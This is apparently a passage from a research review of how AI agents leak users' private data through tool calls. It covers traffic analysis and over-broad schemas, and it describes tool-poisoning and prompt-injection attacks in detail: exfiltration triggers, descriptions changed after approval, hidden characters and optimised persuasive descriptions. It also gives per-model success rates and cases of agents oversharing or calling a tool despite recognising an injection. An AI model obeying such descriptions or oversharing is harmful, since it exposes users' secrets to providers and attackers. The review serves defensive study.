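Seeing a whole task instead of one server's calls added 3.09 points in the paired comparison mentioned earlier, but only about two points according to the overall averages. The overall averages understate the difference because the 4,000 tasks produced 10,645 single-server logs, so a task that used five servers counts five times in the single-server average but once in the whole-task average. Tasks that use many servers also tend to reveal more, so counting them repeatedly raises the single-server average.

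In the paired comparison, which gives each task the same weight on both sides, blind guessing scored 17.95%, guessing from one server's calls scored 24.24%, and guessing from the whole task's calls scored 27.33%. An ordinary provider in this experiment, with one server's calls, could therefore gain 6.29 points over blind guessing, about two thirds of the 9.38 points a gateway could gain with all of them.

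Linking all four of a person's tasks added 6.52 points to the average for a single task. This comparison is fair, since both averages give every person equal weight, but it hides a wide spread:

| Task the observer sees | Attributes right |
|---|---|
| Career learning | 21.57% |
| Health | 23.25% |
| Travel | 28.33% |
| Shopping | 31.86% |
| All four, linked | 32.77% |

An observer who saw only the shopping task did almost as well as one who saw everything. Linking the tasks helped much more when the observer would otherwise have seen only the career task, with a gain of 11.20 points. Health tasks revealed surprisingly little on average across all 17 attributes, but a health task may reveal a lot about an illness and nothing about education or income.

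To link tasks, a provider needs some sign that the calls came from the same person, such as a login. OpenAI's *Reference* for developers lists several other signs that ChatGPT can attach to a tool call, including an anonymised user ID intended for rate limiting and identification. OpenAI also added an anonymised conversation ID in January 2026 so that developers could connect requests within a session, according to its *Plugin UI changelog*.

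An anonymised ID lets a provider link a user's calls from one month to the next, even though it doesn't name the user. ChatGPT can also send a rough location with the call, which may include the city, time zone, latitude and longitude. Duan and colleagues' attacker had to infer the user's city from the calls and usually failed. A provider that receives the city in this location hint doesn't have to infer it, even if the agent has removed unnecessary details from every argument.

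According to the Model Context Protocol (MCP) changelog, the current version removes the protocol's session identifier, which was a built-in way to link calls. A server that needs to keep data between calls, such as the contents of a shopping basket, now issues a handle, which the agent sends back as an ordinary argument. The handle links calls just as well as the session identifier did, but only for tools that use one.

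Some providers can gather a good deal within a single task, simply because the agent calls them so often. Search engines are the clearest case. Gurung, Gella and colleagues (2026), in *MosaicLeaks*, gave research agents questions that mostly required both private company documents and web searches, then had a language model read nothing but the searches. In one of their examples, an agent searches twice for the growth in a shop's online traffic in 2020. It finds the answer, 15%, in an internal document and uses that number in a search on another subject. No single search states that the shop's traffic grew by 15%, but someone who reads all three can work it out. (An agent can also draw such conclusions itself and pass them on to another tool, which is a separate problem.)

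Gurung and colleagues ran what they describe as a stress test, in which an observer sees every search an agent makes during one task, in order and with nothing else mixed in. With a small Qwen model as the agent, the observer recovered at least part of a private fact in 34.0% of tasks. After they trained the agent to answer more questions correctly, this rose to 51.8%. The trained agent made about twice as many searches, 7.4 per task instead of 3.8, which gave the observer more to read.

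*MosaicLeaks* also shows how much such percentages depend on the model used to measure leakage. On the same 100 tasks, the untrained agent leaked in 38.3% of cases when StepFun-3.5-Flash both made the guesses and marked them, and in 52.0% when Claude Opus 4.7 did both. The ranking of agents by leakage was the same with either model.

This is a reason to trust comparisons within a study more than the absolute rates. In the IntentMiner test, the three judges' scores for the same attacker differed by at most 3.83 points, so the judges were consistent with each other, but a person might still have disagreed with them. Model judgement matters less in PrivacyTrace, where the judge sees only the predicted value and the true one, fixed rules settle the simple cases, and doubtful answers count as wrong.

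Yao and colleagues suggest, but did not test, having a trusted third party relay calls anonymously so that a provider couldn't tie them to a user. This would break the links in the provider's logs, but the relay would see every call to every tool. That is the gateway's position, the most revealing one in Duan and colleagues' results, so the user would need a good reason to trust the relay.

### What destinations and timing reveal

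Where the agent runs determines what a network observer can see despite encryption. An agent on the user's own computer contacts websites and tool servers directly, so an observer can list them. If the agent runs on a company's servers, an observer near the user sees only traffic to and from that company.

Jeong and colleagues studied agents that run locally. Their attacker runs the same sort of agent on sample questions, records which domains it visits, and shows a language model five of these lists with the matching questions. The model then guesses the question behind a new list. The guesses scored 0.77 out of 1 for having the same purpose as the real question and 0.735 for calling for the same kind of source. The reported figure of over 73% covers these two measures. The guesses scored only 0.52 for being about the same specific subject. An internet provider could more easily tell that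 someone was researching a medical treatment than which treatment it was.

These scores need careful interpretation because guesses based on very little information still score well above zero. When the attacker could see only 2% of the domains, guesses scored 0.345 for purpose. Adding visit times didn't consistently improve the scores, so most of the information seems to be in the site names.

To study personal traits, Jeong and colleagues used synthetic personas and observed each one for up to seven sessions. Between the third and seventh sessions, the average score rose from 0.48 to 0.56 for psychological traits and from 0.39 to 0.45 for demographic traits. The highest scores were for health insurance (0.98) and veteran status (0.90). These are less impressive than they look, since most people aren't veterans and an attacker could do well by always guessing that someone isn't one. PrivacyTrace's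 comparison with blind guessing is meant to correct for this.

If an agent runs on a company's servers, the sizes and timing of packets can reveal which agent someone is using. An image generator sends text, pauses, and then sends a large burst of data, while a plain conversation produces a fairly even flow. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* describes AgentPrint, a system that learns these patterns. It distinguished 50 agents with an F1-score, a combined measure of missed and false identifications, of 0.866 out of 1. It then guessed users' occupations from the mix of agents they used. Given three guesses among 12 occupational groups, it was right 73.9% of the time for simulated users in jobs where language models are most useful, and 58.9% of the time across all jobs. If the groups were equally common, chance would give 25%.

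The study also included 49 real people, for whom the success rate was 69.1%. This is rare evidence from outside a simulation, but the guesses relied on the participants' preferences among agents, and with so few people the margin of error is about 13 percentage points.

More recent work reports higher accuracy, but under conditions that are not much more realistic. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) identified which of six kinds of prompt a user had sent with 76.7% accuracy, and which of ten kinds of task a team of agents was working on with up to 90.7%. Their attacker knows the possible categories in advance and knows where each interaction starts and ends. The researchers also used only 60 prompts, which they sent to each model repeatedly, so it is unclear how well the attack would work on prompts outside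 that set.

Local agents could reduce this exposure fairly easily by visiting fewer sites. Jeong and colleagues found that reports based on a tenth of the usual domains were about as good as before; a language model scored them 8.54 instead of 8.55. The attacker's score for purpose fell from 0.77 to 0.61. A VPN would do more because it hides all the destinations from the internet provider. With either measure, the providers that the agent still calls receive the full arguments of those calls.

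## Schemas that ask for more than the tool needs

The provider partly controls a tool call's arguments through its schema, which works as a request for data even if it describes every field accurately and contains no hidden instructions.

WebMCP is a proposed way for websites to offer tools to agents in the browser. Huang (2025), in *Privacy and security considerations for WebMCP*, gives the example of a shopping tool called get_dresses, which is harmless if its only parameters are size and price. If it also has parameters for age, pregnancy and location, an agent that knows these facts may fill them in, and the shop can build a profile of a user who never gave it a name. The WebMCP proposal describes an agent supplying a dress size that the user didn't mention, because the agent already knows it. The schema lists size and pregnancy in the same way, even though the shop needs the size to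 find a dress that fits and doesn't need to know about a pregnancy.

### How a model fills in the fields

According to Adobe's *Action and widget fields*, a guide for companies that build tools for language models, the model uses each field's description to find the right value in the user's message. The model can also draw on anything else in its context, as the dress size example shows.

The model is under pressure to fill a required field, because a call without it is invalid. It can ask the user, invent a value or abandon the call, but copying a plausible value is easier if one is already in its context. An optional field can stay empty, though its presence suggests that a value would be useful. Fu and Fu found that unprotected agents often copied optional details from profiles, insurance records and medical notes into their calls.

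Free-text fields such as "query", "notes" and "context" accept any text. A sentence about chemotherapy would look wrong in a date field, and an automatic format check could reject it, but the same sentence looks normal in a notes field.

Strict types only partly solve this. A schema can include too many fields or accept too much detail in one field, and a type limits only the detail. A "pregnant" field would be yes-or-no, about as narrow as a type can be, but it could still collect information the tool doesn't need. Even with numeric types, two coordinates can identify a single building.

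### The same question sent to two weather tools

Suppose the user who asked about Thursday's weather near their oncologist adds that they will be walking to the subway after treatment. One weather tool has two free-text fields, location and context. Another has a date field and a city field limited to a fixed list of values. The calls below are invented, but each would be valid.

| | Broad tool | Narrow tool |
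|---|---|---|
| First field | Location: Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center, 1275 York Avenue, New York | City: New York, NY |
| Second field | Context: Thursday afternoon, walking to the subway after cancer treatment | Date: next Thursday's date |
| What the provider can conclude | The user is probably a cancer patient who will be at this address on Thursday | Someone wants to know about New York on Thursday |

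The broad tool has no date field, so the agent has to put the day in the context field. Because it writes a phrase there instead of a date, it can easily include the reason for the question too.

The narrow tool loses some functionality. A list of cities leaves out mountain trails and lakes, and one forecast for all of New York may be wrong for the beach. Rounding coordinates to one decimal place would fix most of these problems. A tenth of a degree of latitude is about 11 kilometres, which is precise enough for a forecast but too coarse to identify a hospital.

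The answer is just as personal without the context field, because the model already has the details of the treatment and the walk. The provider can return an hourly forecast for the whole day, and the model can pick out the afternoon and suggest a taxi. The provider never learns why the user asked. This only works when the provider can give a general answer. It wouldn't work for a restaurant order with a nut allergy, because the kitchen has to know about the allergy.

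The fixed list also matters more than the field's name, because an agent can still enter "Memorial Sloan Kettering, New York" in a "city" field that accepts any text. The user's own software has to check the value before sending it, since a server can reject a value only after receiving it.

### What real schemas ask for

The main counts of real schemas come from *custom GPTs*, versions of ChatGPT that developers set up for a particular purpose. A GPT can include *Actions*, tools that connect it to outside services. Wu, Jaff and colleagues collected 119,274 GPTs and 4,592 Actions in May 2024 for *An In-Depth Investigation of Data Collection in LLM App Ecosystems* (2025). They had GPT-4o sort each field into one of 145 types of data based on its description, without running the Actions at scale. Human reviewers checked 2,013 of these descriptions and found that the model had chosen the right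 type about 92% of the time.

Half of the Actions asked for five or more items of data, and a fifth asked for ten or more. Among GPTs with Actions, 46.5% had one that asked for a search query, 6.5% for an email address, 0.7% for a password and 0.1% for a medical record. The last figure doesn't measure how often health information reaches these services, because people also put their symptoms into search queries, and a count based on field descriptions records only that the tool asked for a query.

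Healthy Chef, a GPT that Wu and colleagues tested, shows how much the schema can matter. It suggests recipes and contains two Actions, which received different data from the same conversation. The recipe service received the user's ingredients and dietary preferences, while an advertising service called Adzedek received the whole query, including health information that it didn't need.

Hou, Zhao and Wang (2024), in *On the (In)Security of LLM App Stores*, compared what apps collected with what their privacy policies allowed. They gathered 786,036 apps from six stores and found 1,366 that collected sensitive personal information in violation of their own policies. The researchers had schemas for outside services for only 5,498 apps, all from OpenAI's store. If all 1,366 come from that group, they make up about a quarter of it, though only a tiny share of all the apps gathered.

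More recently, Shayesteh and Wilson's *From Conventional Web Privacy to Agentic Disclosure* (2026) examined 2,344 specifications for GPT Actions. According to Fu and Fu, 36.9% of them, or about 865, had at least one weakly constrained free-text field, such as query, notes or context. Some of those tools are presumably search engines, which need a query field. The figure measures opportunities for leakage, not what agents actually put in the fields.

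Fu and Fu did look at what agents send, on a much smaller scale. They took schemas from 26 public MCP servers, including Shopify's and GitHub's, wrote a privacy-sensitive scenario around each and recorded the arguments the agent sent. Without protection, the agent completed every task but leaked in 24 of the 26. It sent 84.2% of the values it should have withheld or asked the user about first. Because the researchers chose scenarios with something to leak, these rates are probably well above those for everyday use.

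Neither this test nor the counts of Actions can show how much of the leakage the schema causes. Measuring that would require sending the same requests to two versions of the same tool, one with a broad schema and one with a narrow schema.

### Rules for the people who write schemas

A careful developer can use narrow types, offer fixed choices and state the purpose of each field, for example "City only, used to select the forecast area". The stated purpose gives the model a reason to leave out the street address, and a later filter can check the value against it. But the statement is only as reliable as the developer who writes it. Wu and colleagues found that privacy policies clearly disclosed all the data collected for only 5.8% of Actions, although for nearly half they clearly disclosed more than half of it.

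Companies that run tool directories can also set rules. At the time of Wu and colleagues' study, OpenAI stated in its policies that it might not review Actions, and it had recently lifted its restrictions on advertising in GPTs. OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines*, which now cover the add-ons listed in ChatGPT's directory, are much stricter. They ban advertising and require every input field to relate directly to the tool's stated purpose. Developers may not ask for the full conversation, or for broad context "just in case". They may ask for a short statement of what the user wants, but only if it meaningfully improves how the tool works and collects no more than the request reasonably needs.

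The broad weather tool would probably break these rules because of its context field. The narrow one might too, because OpenAI tells developers to avoid fields for a city or coordinates and to get any location they need through a separate channel that the user's software controls. This makes sense for "What's the weather here?", since the software can apply the user's privacy settings. But the coarse location that ChatGPT shares is the user's own, and someone in Chicago who asks about New York needs a forecast for New York. The rule is presumably meant for tools that need the user's location, although the guidelines make no exception for other tools.

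Anthropic's Software Directory Policy has a more general rule. Software may collect only the data from the user's context that it needs to function, and may not collect extra conversation data, even for logging. It also may not extract anything from Claude's memory or chat history. The policy has no rule about specific types of field. Anthropic's review checklist allows tools that accept free-form queries or request bodies, as long as the description names the service that will receive them.

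Enforcement is lighter than the policy's wording suggests. Anthropic scans each submission automatically and by default lists it as a "Community" connector. Reviewers test every tool by hand only if Anthropic selects the connector for "Verified" status, and Anthropic warns that even this isn't a security audit. According to Anthropic's *Manage your listing after publishing*, developers can later add or change tools without resubmitting, and no re-review is scheduled. A developer could therefore get a weather tool listed with two narrow fields and add a context field the following week.

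Confirmation prompts may not alert the user to the new field either. Anthropic requires developers to label tools that only read data, and Claude can run those tools without asking the user each time, depending on the settings. A weather lookup changes nothing on the server, so it counts as read-only no matter how much personal information the provider receives through its fields.

### Who benefits from a broad field

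All of these rules depend on the provider's cooperation, and the provider may have good reasons to prefer a broad schema. The user's full query was useful to Adzedek for choosing advertisements. Adobe's editor for building tools has an analytics tab with settings for "User intent collection". Collecting intent only for analytics seems to fall outside OpenAI's exception, but the same field could also improve the results, and an outsider would have trouble telling which purpose came first.

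Broad fields also save work, because a single notes field lets a restaurant learn about allergies, wheelchairs and birthdays without predicting every request. A fixed list would protect some diners' privacy but leave others unable to ask for what they need. A field description that invites "anything we should know about you" is more worrying, because it is written to draw information out of the agent.

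Judging fields by how sensitive they sound doesn't work well. In a post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Data sharing consent dialog misrepresents form field schema as actual user PII*, the developer of Formesign, a form-building app, complained that ChatGPT was warning users that they were about to share their social security number and bank account. The app was only receiving the names of blank fields, such as "bank account", for a form that other people would fill in later. The developer expected the warning to make users refuse legitimate requests.

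A better test would be to check whether the field changes the result. A reviewer could request the same forecast with the context field filled in and then with it empty. If the forecasts match across a good range of requests, the tool doesn't need the field. A determined provider could defeat this test by making trivial changes to the results. The test also wouldn't work for a restaurant's notes field, because the notes affect what the kitchen does rather than what the tool returns.

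## Descriptions written to extract the agent's context

A provider can use a tool's description to ask for more information than an agent would normally put into a call. In *tool poisoning*, someone writes a description, or another part of a tool's listing, to make the model do something the user didn't ask for, such as copying the conversation into an argument.

A person browsing a directory reads a tool description as documentation, but a model may treat it as an instruction, which makes tool poisoning a form of prompt injection. The MCP message format doesn't help the model distinguish the two. Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) note in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* that the description field has no length limit, no content rules and no machine-readable security label.

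A model can't simply ignore every instruction in a tool description, because harmless descriptions contain useful ones. Shaikh and Montaruli collected 125 harmless descriptions from public MCP servers, and at least six included an instruction to use another tool. One such instruction, "Use read_text_file instead", helps a model avoid opening a text file with the wrong tool.

### From installation to disclosure

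Suppose the weather company wants to know why people ask about the weather. It adds a free-text field to its tool and claims in the description that a good forecast depends on the full conversation. The user's remark about their oncologist can then reach the company in five steps.

| Step | With the weather tool | What would stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Installation | The user connects the tool | A directory refuses to list it, or the user declines it |
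| Loading | The host puts the description into the model's context | The host rejects the description |
| Selection | The model chooses the tool to answer the question | The model prefers another tool |
| Copying | The model writes the conversation into the text field | The model leaves it out, or the schema has no field that could hold it |
| Transmission | The client sends the call | The user or a filter blocks the call |

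A malicious provider writes the tool's schema as well as its description, so it is unlikely to limit a parameter to a fixed list of cities. A host could refuse free-text fields from unknown providers, but that would block search engines as well as poisoned tools.

A remote provider needs no malicious code, because it receives the text in the call itself. Code matters more for tools that run on the user's computer. In *MalTool*, Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026) explain that a tool's code normally can't see the user's prompt unless the agent passes it as an argument, but that an installed tool inherits the agent's access to files, including stored memory and passwords. They had language models write 1,300 malicious tools, for one to three cents each with commercial models, and hid malicious functions in 5,727 real tools. Existing scanners missed many of these and flagged many harmless tools. Scanners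 that read source code can't examine a remote tool if the provider keeps the code private.

### The first demonstrations

Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (1 April 2025) introduced the term "tool poisoning attack". The company's researchers gave the coding agent Cursor a calculator tool with an extra text field. The tool's description contained an instruction to fill this field with the contents of private files, including the keys the user's computer uses to log in to other machines. Cursor read the files and sent them. It asked the user to confirm the call, but the dialog didn't show the whole argument.

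The same month, Trail of Bits' *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history* described a tool disguised as a spelling and compliance checker. Its description instructed the model to send the tool the entire conversation once the phrase "thank you" appeared, which the security company chose because people type it so often. An attacker could instead have the model wait for something that looks like a bank account number. Until the trigger appeared, the tool would do nothing suspicious, so a reviewer who tried it only briefly might miss the attack.

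A tool can extract the agent's context even if its description contains no instruction, as *Exploiting MCP Tool Parameters* (Pearcy, 2025) showed in May. Pearcy, a researcher at the security company HiddenLayer, left a calculator's description as "Add two numbers" and added fields whose names suggested what belonged in them. Claude Sonnet 3.7, running in Claude's desktop app, filled them with the conversation history, the inputs and outputs of earlier calls to other tools, and the system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions. Its responses varied between attempts. This is an extreme case of a schema that collects more information than the tool needs, and anyone who looked at the field names would notice.

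Pearcy recommends that clients refuse to run any tool that has fields its code never uses. A client could check this for a tool installed locally, but not for one that runs on a provider's server.

These demonstrations showed that the attacks were possible in the spring of 2025. None of them came with a success rate.

### Steering a tool that belongs to someone else

The model's context includes every connected tool's description, so a poisoned description can also change how the agent uses other tools, even if the agent never calls the tool with the poisoned description. In Invariant Labs' second experiment, the calculator's description included a false technical rule about a trusted email tool. The agent then sent all emails to the attacker, even when the user had named another recipient.

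A week later, Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) applied this to private messages. The researchers connected an agent to a trusted WhatsApp tool and to a trivia tool of their own. The trivia tool had a harmless description when the user approved it and a different one the second time its server started. With the new description in its context, the agent redirected a WhatsApp message to the attacker's number and added the user's message history to it. The confirmation dialog seemed to show only "Hi", because the rest of the message was out of view to the right.

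In this attack the data leaves through WhatsApp, and the trivia server receives nothing. The attacker only needs somewhere to receive the data, such as a phone number or an email address.

Sandboxing the trivia tool wouldn't have helped, because the tool's code was harmless and didn't have to run. The agent sent the messages, using the WhatsApp permissions the user had given it. A sandbox limits which files a program can open and which network connections it can make, so it is a sensible precaution against the malicious code in *MalTool*.

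Later attacks are harder to spot. Shaikh and Montaruli cite a success rate of 84.2% for MCP-ITP, a system that automatically writes descriptions aimed at other tools. *Labels Are Not Endpoints* (2026) mentions ShareLock, an attack that spreads its text over several descriptions, so checking descriptions one at a time could presumably miss it.

### What has changed in products

The trivia tool's trick fails if the client *pins* the tool. The client stores a fingerprint of the description and schema that the user approved and checks it against whatever the server sends later. If the fingerprint no longer matches, the client can keep the old version or ask the user to approve the new one.

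MCP doesn't require new approval when a tool description changes. Rashidi (2026), in *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol*, tried eight ways of getting malicious text to a model through MCP. None of them forced a new approval, even when the server changed a description the user had already accepted.

OpenAI does something close to pinning for tools in ChatGPT's directory. Under an earlier rule, quoted in the forum thread *Widget uri versioning and app resubmission*, descriptions were "locked for safety" after publication, and developers had to resubmit a tool to change one. According to OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin*, the company now scans listed servers daily. When a description changes, ChatGPT keeps using the old one until the new one passes automated checks. New tools also stay unavailable until they pass. This is quicker for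 developers, but an attacker who wants to change a description now only has to get past an automated check.

OpenAI keeps a copy of the tool's definition but not the server's code. OpenAI's *Remote MCP server review requirements* allow a developer to change the code and the results it returns without a new review, as long as the published definition still works. A provider can therefore start keeping or selling the arguments it receives without changing anything that OpenAI scans.

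Anthropic rejects tools from its directory if their descriptions contain hidden text, direct Claude to tools the user didn't request, or interfere with its use of other tools. These rules would exclude the 2025 attacks if a reviewer or scanner noticed them, but developers can change a listed tool without resubmitting it. The rules also don't cover servers that people connect on their own.

In June, Microsoft (2026) published a warning about poisoned descriptions that uses a finance team's agent as its example. The team adds a third-party tool that checks suppliers' bank details, and approves it without a separate security review. Later, an update changes only the tool's description, which now directs the agent to attach a summary of the last thirty unpaid invoices to each call, supposedly to help detect fraud. When an analyst asks a routine question about a supplier, the agent gives a plausible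 answer but also sends the invoice summary to the tool's provider. Microsoft reports that attackers used such techniques against a growing range of companies' agents in 2026, but it doesn't name any victims or say how many there were.

Microsoft advises reviewing a changed description as strictly as a changed system prompt. With pinning, the finance team would learn that the description had changed, but someone would still have to recognise the invoice request as malicious. If most alerts are about corrected typos, people will probably start approving changes by habit. Pinning also doesn't protect against a description that was malicious when the user first approved it.

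Developers who build their own agents mostly have to add these checks themselves. Shaikh and Montaruli examined the code of 11 frameworks, the software libraries that connect models to tools, and found that none checked descriptions for malicious content. They sent five reports to four organisations, which rejected all five. LangChain's maintainers replied that their library was "not the appropriate place for any sort of validation". Microsoft's security team answered that AutoGen, a Microsoft framework, documents MCP servers as trusted, which seems to conflict with the company's own warning.

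### ContextLeak: persuasion without an order

The malicious descriptions in the Invariant Labs and Trail of Bits demonstrations would look strange to anyone who read them in full, but Jia, Wang and colleagues produced descriptions that look ordinary in *ContextLeak* (August 2026).

In one experiment, a language model wrote names and descriptions for a malicious tool, and each was tested on an agent that also had a few harmless tools and was working for a simulated user. The 800 simulated users had requests in ten areas, including email, travel and medicine. A description scored zero if the agent didn't choose the tool. Otherwise it scored between 1 and 2, with a higher score the more of the user's context the agent copied into the arguments. Reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce high-scoring text, gradually improved the descriptions over 300 rounds.

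The resulting descriptions present the tool as a reliable starting point for every request and its inputs as technically necessary. They contain no explicit instruction for the model to disclose anything.

Jia and colleagues tested the descriptions on 200 other simulated users. The *selection rate* is the share of users for whom the agent chose the malicious tool. For those users only, the researchers compared the argument A with the true context C:

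score = 1 − L(A, C) / max(|A|, |C|)

Here L is the smallest number of words one must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other, and |A| and |C| are the lengths of the texts. If the agent copies a 100-word conversation but leaves out 15 words, the score is 0.85. For lists of installed tools, the comparable measure is recall, the share of the tools' names that appear in the argument.

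| Context | Selection rate | Recovery when selected | Recovery across all users |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's prompt | 92% | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| Conversation history | 89% | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| List of tools | 86% | 0.65 | 0.56 |

The last column multiplies the other two, so a user counts as zero if the agent didn't choose the tool. The attack recovered prompts almost completely and conversations fairly well. The recovered conversations scored 0.96 on a separate measure of similarity in meaning, though such a score can stay high when a detail is missing.

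These agents apparently ran on Qwen-3-8B, a small open model from 2025 that the researchers had also used to train the attack. The same approach also worked on models not used in the training. GPT-4.1, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1, all from 2025, chose the malicious tool for 56% to 85% of users, depending on the model and the type of context. When they chose it, recovery was at least 0.84.

The result was much weaker in a test with a commercial product. Claude Code, running the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose the malicious tool in 22 of 100 cases, with a recovery score of 0.77 when it did. It had 20 tools, whereas the simulated users had only a handful. The test doesn't show whether the weaker result was due to the additional tools or the better model.

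All these rates assume that the user has already installed the malicious tool. The attack tends to disrupt the user's task, because in most cases the agent called the malicious tool first and then called no others. The malicious tool therefore couldn't collect results from other tools, and a user who kept getting poor answers might well remove it.

### Scanning descriptions and showing them to users

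Jia and colleagues tested four detectors on 200 ContextLeak descriptions and 200 harmless ones. The detectors missed 97% to 100% of the malicious descriptions and flagged at most 2% of the harmless ones. One detector, Ant Group's MCPScan, can also analyse a tool's code, but the code in this test was harmless.

Shaikh and Montaruli had more success on cruder attacks with a simple scanner that checks for typical instruction wording, encoded text and unusual length. It rejected 20 of their 45 attack scenarios and raised false alarms on 9 of the 125 harmless descriptions. Every rejection came from the wording check. The scanner missed attacks phrased as company policy or written in another language, and it couldn't catch malicious text that arrived in a tool's results.

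Scanning tool descriptions takes little effort and would probably stop someone who copied an attack from a 2025 blog post. But a more careful attacker can run the same scanner and reword the description until it passes.

Invariant Labs recommended showing users the full description, including the parts meant for the model. Users who read it can spot blatant instructions, but most won't read several paragraphs describing a calculator tool. A ContextLeak description would look like ordinary marketing even to those who read it.

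The text on the approval screen may also differ from the text the model receives. Rashidi found that one of the eight techniques left nothing for a reviewer to see, because it uses characters that most programs don't display. The approval screen can prevent this by showing exactly what the model will receive, with a visible mark for any character it can't display. Rashidi's experiment tested whether hidden text reaches the model, not whether the model follows it. In Shaikh and Montaruli's tests, all 209 attacks of this type failed.

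### Training models to resist

The best evidence on recent models also comes from Shaikh and Montaruli. In July 2026 they tested 18 models on 45 attack scenarios, using the 11 frameworks and a direct connection to the model. Each agent could access a file containing a planted secret and had ordinary tools for reading files and contacting websites. The attacks succeeded 22.9% of the time, but the rate depended heavily on the model.

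| Model | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

The runs counted as successful include more than confirmed leaks. The secret verifiably reached the researchers' server in 255 runs, about 3% of those with a verdict. In roughly half of the successful runs, the agent called a tool on the attacker's own server, which in the experiment logged the call without sending anything on. A real provider would have received whatever the call contained. The true disclosure rate is therefore probably between 3% and 22.9%.

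The choice of framework mattered much less, with nine of the twelve setups between 23.4% and 26.1%. One of the exceptions, Pydantic AI, had a rate of 16.6% because it doesn't allow two tools with the same name. This blocked the 14 scenarios in which the malicious tool reused a trusted tool's name, although it doesn't check what descriptions contain.

In 4 of the 10 successful attacks on Claude Sonnet 5, the model identified the text as a prompt injection but still made the call.

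Some researchers have found that more capable models are easier to exploit, perhaps because they follow instructions better. *Weighing the Envelope* (2026) reports this tendency for MCPTox, a benchmark with 1,348 malicious cases built on 45 real MCP servers, and Jia and colleagues saw signs of it in their results. The July tests don't support a general rule. Anthropic's newer models resisted far better than its older ones, but Mistral Large 3 did worse than Mistral Large 2, which had a rate of 21.6%. A developer's training methods seem to matter more than the model's capability.

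Jia and colleagues also tested versions of Llama-3-8B that other researchers had trained to resist prompt injection. In the tests on prompts, the original model chose the malicious tool for 43% of users. Training with StruQ cut this to 8% and SecAlign to 10%, but Meta-SecAlign left it at 42%. Jia and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to damage to the model's ability to use tools. The quality of its tool-call arguments did fall, from 3.55 out of 10 to 2.83 with StruQ and 2.57 with SecAlign. But its rate of choosing the right tool barely changed, going from 18% to 15% and 17%. Because the model chose the right tool less than one time in five even before this training, these results are a poor basis for judging how much such training would impair a capable agent.

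Training can still work against a malicious description that has passed every earlier check. The low rates for the newest Claude models are encouraging, but they come from a fixed set of attacks based on published techniques, and Shaikh and Montaruli acknowledge that some models may have seen similar attacks in training. Neither they nor Jia and colleagues tested Claude Fable 5 against descriptions optimised as ContextLeak's were, so its 0.4% rate may not hold against an attacker who keeps rewriting a description until the model complies.

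## Why agents put too much into call arguments

An honest tool can receive as much private detail as a malicious one, because agents often send it without being asked. In the weather example, the agent disclosed the cancer centre's address even though nobody had tried to obtain it. Li and Xu ran a small controlled study to measure how common such oversharing is.

The researchers wrote 20 everyday requests that contained personal information, such as checking the weather near a doctor's office or emailing a manager to ask for a day off. Each request came with one or two tools for weather, calendars, search, email or maps, and the researchers labelled which private details those tools needed. They ran every request twice on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.3-70B, first with an ordinary prompt to be helpful and then with explicit instructions, with examples, to minimise private data, for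 a total of 120 API calls.

With the ordinary prompt, 81% to 88% of the resulting tool calls contained at least one unnecessary private detail, compared with 36% to 76% with the privacy instructions. Even with the ordinary prompt, the models sent only 35% to 41% of the unnecessary details available to them, or about one per call.

One request asked about the weather for a cardiology appointment. The weather tool needed only "Cleveland, OH", but it received a street address and, in a context field, "cardiology appointment at 2pm". In the request for a day off, all three models told the manager about the user's "severe anxiety and panic attacks since the layoffs". An email tool has to receive the full text of the email, so the leak that matters in that case is to the manager.

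Some of the labels are debatable. All three models gave a calendar entry the title "Couples Counseling with Dr. Patricia Hoffman", though Li and Xu thought "Appointment" was enough. Many people would want their own calendar to show which appointment it was. Five requests leaked information regardless of the prompt, including a search about bankruptcy and directions from the user's home to a rehabilitation centre. A map service can't give those directions without both addresses, so some of what looks like persistent oversharing may be necessary.

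The study is also small, with roughly 20 tool calls per model and prompt, so one call changes a percentage by about five points. Llama's improvement under the privacy instructions, from 81.0% to 76.2%, is about that size.

### Newer models

All three models date from 2024, so they were already old when the paper appeared in August 2026. Newer models still overshare. Hu and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, among other agents, put forbidden facts into tool arguments.

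*AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested the most recent models, running 12 combinations of model and agent software on 936 tasks in applications such as Gmail, Slack and WhatsApp. It counted a leak when private information reached someone who shouldn't have it. Claude Opus 5 leaked in 32.5% of tasks when running in Claude Code, and Gemini 3.8 Flash leaked in 94.4% in Google's agent software. GPT-6 Astra leaked in 36.9% or 45.0%, depending on the software. In one case, it sent a hiring manager an update on a job candidate that included a sensitive record from the background check.

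These rates are much higher than everyday use would produce. Guo and colleagues worded the tasks to encourage leaks, for example by asking for a "self-contained" briefing, and kept only the tasks on which a test agent running GPT-5.6 Sol had already leaked. The recipients were people such as coworkers and clients, not tool providers. The results are useful for comparing models, but they don't show whether agents have improved since GPT-4o.

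Privacy instructions still help only partly. *PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 200 scenarios in which an agent writes a message, a post or another final action. *AgentPrivArena* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) had agents carry out 389 tasks with working email, chat and calendar services. The table combines their results with Li and Xu's. Each study counted something different, so only the two figures in the same row are comparable.

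| What the researchers counted | Model | Ordinary prompt | Privacy prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls with an unnecessary detail | GPT-4o | 81.5% | 36.0% |
| Tool calls with an unnecessary detail | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 87.5% | 50.0% |
| Tool calls with an unnecessary detail | Llama-3.3-70B | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Final actions that leaked | GPT-5.5 | 23.3% | 14.5% |
| Final actions that leaked | Claude Opus 4.7 | 34.1% | 22.8% |
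| Tasks that leaked | GPT-5.4 | 33.4% | 27.1% |
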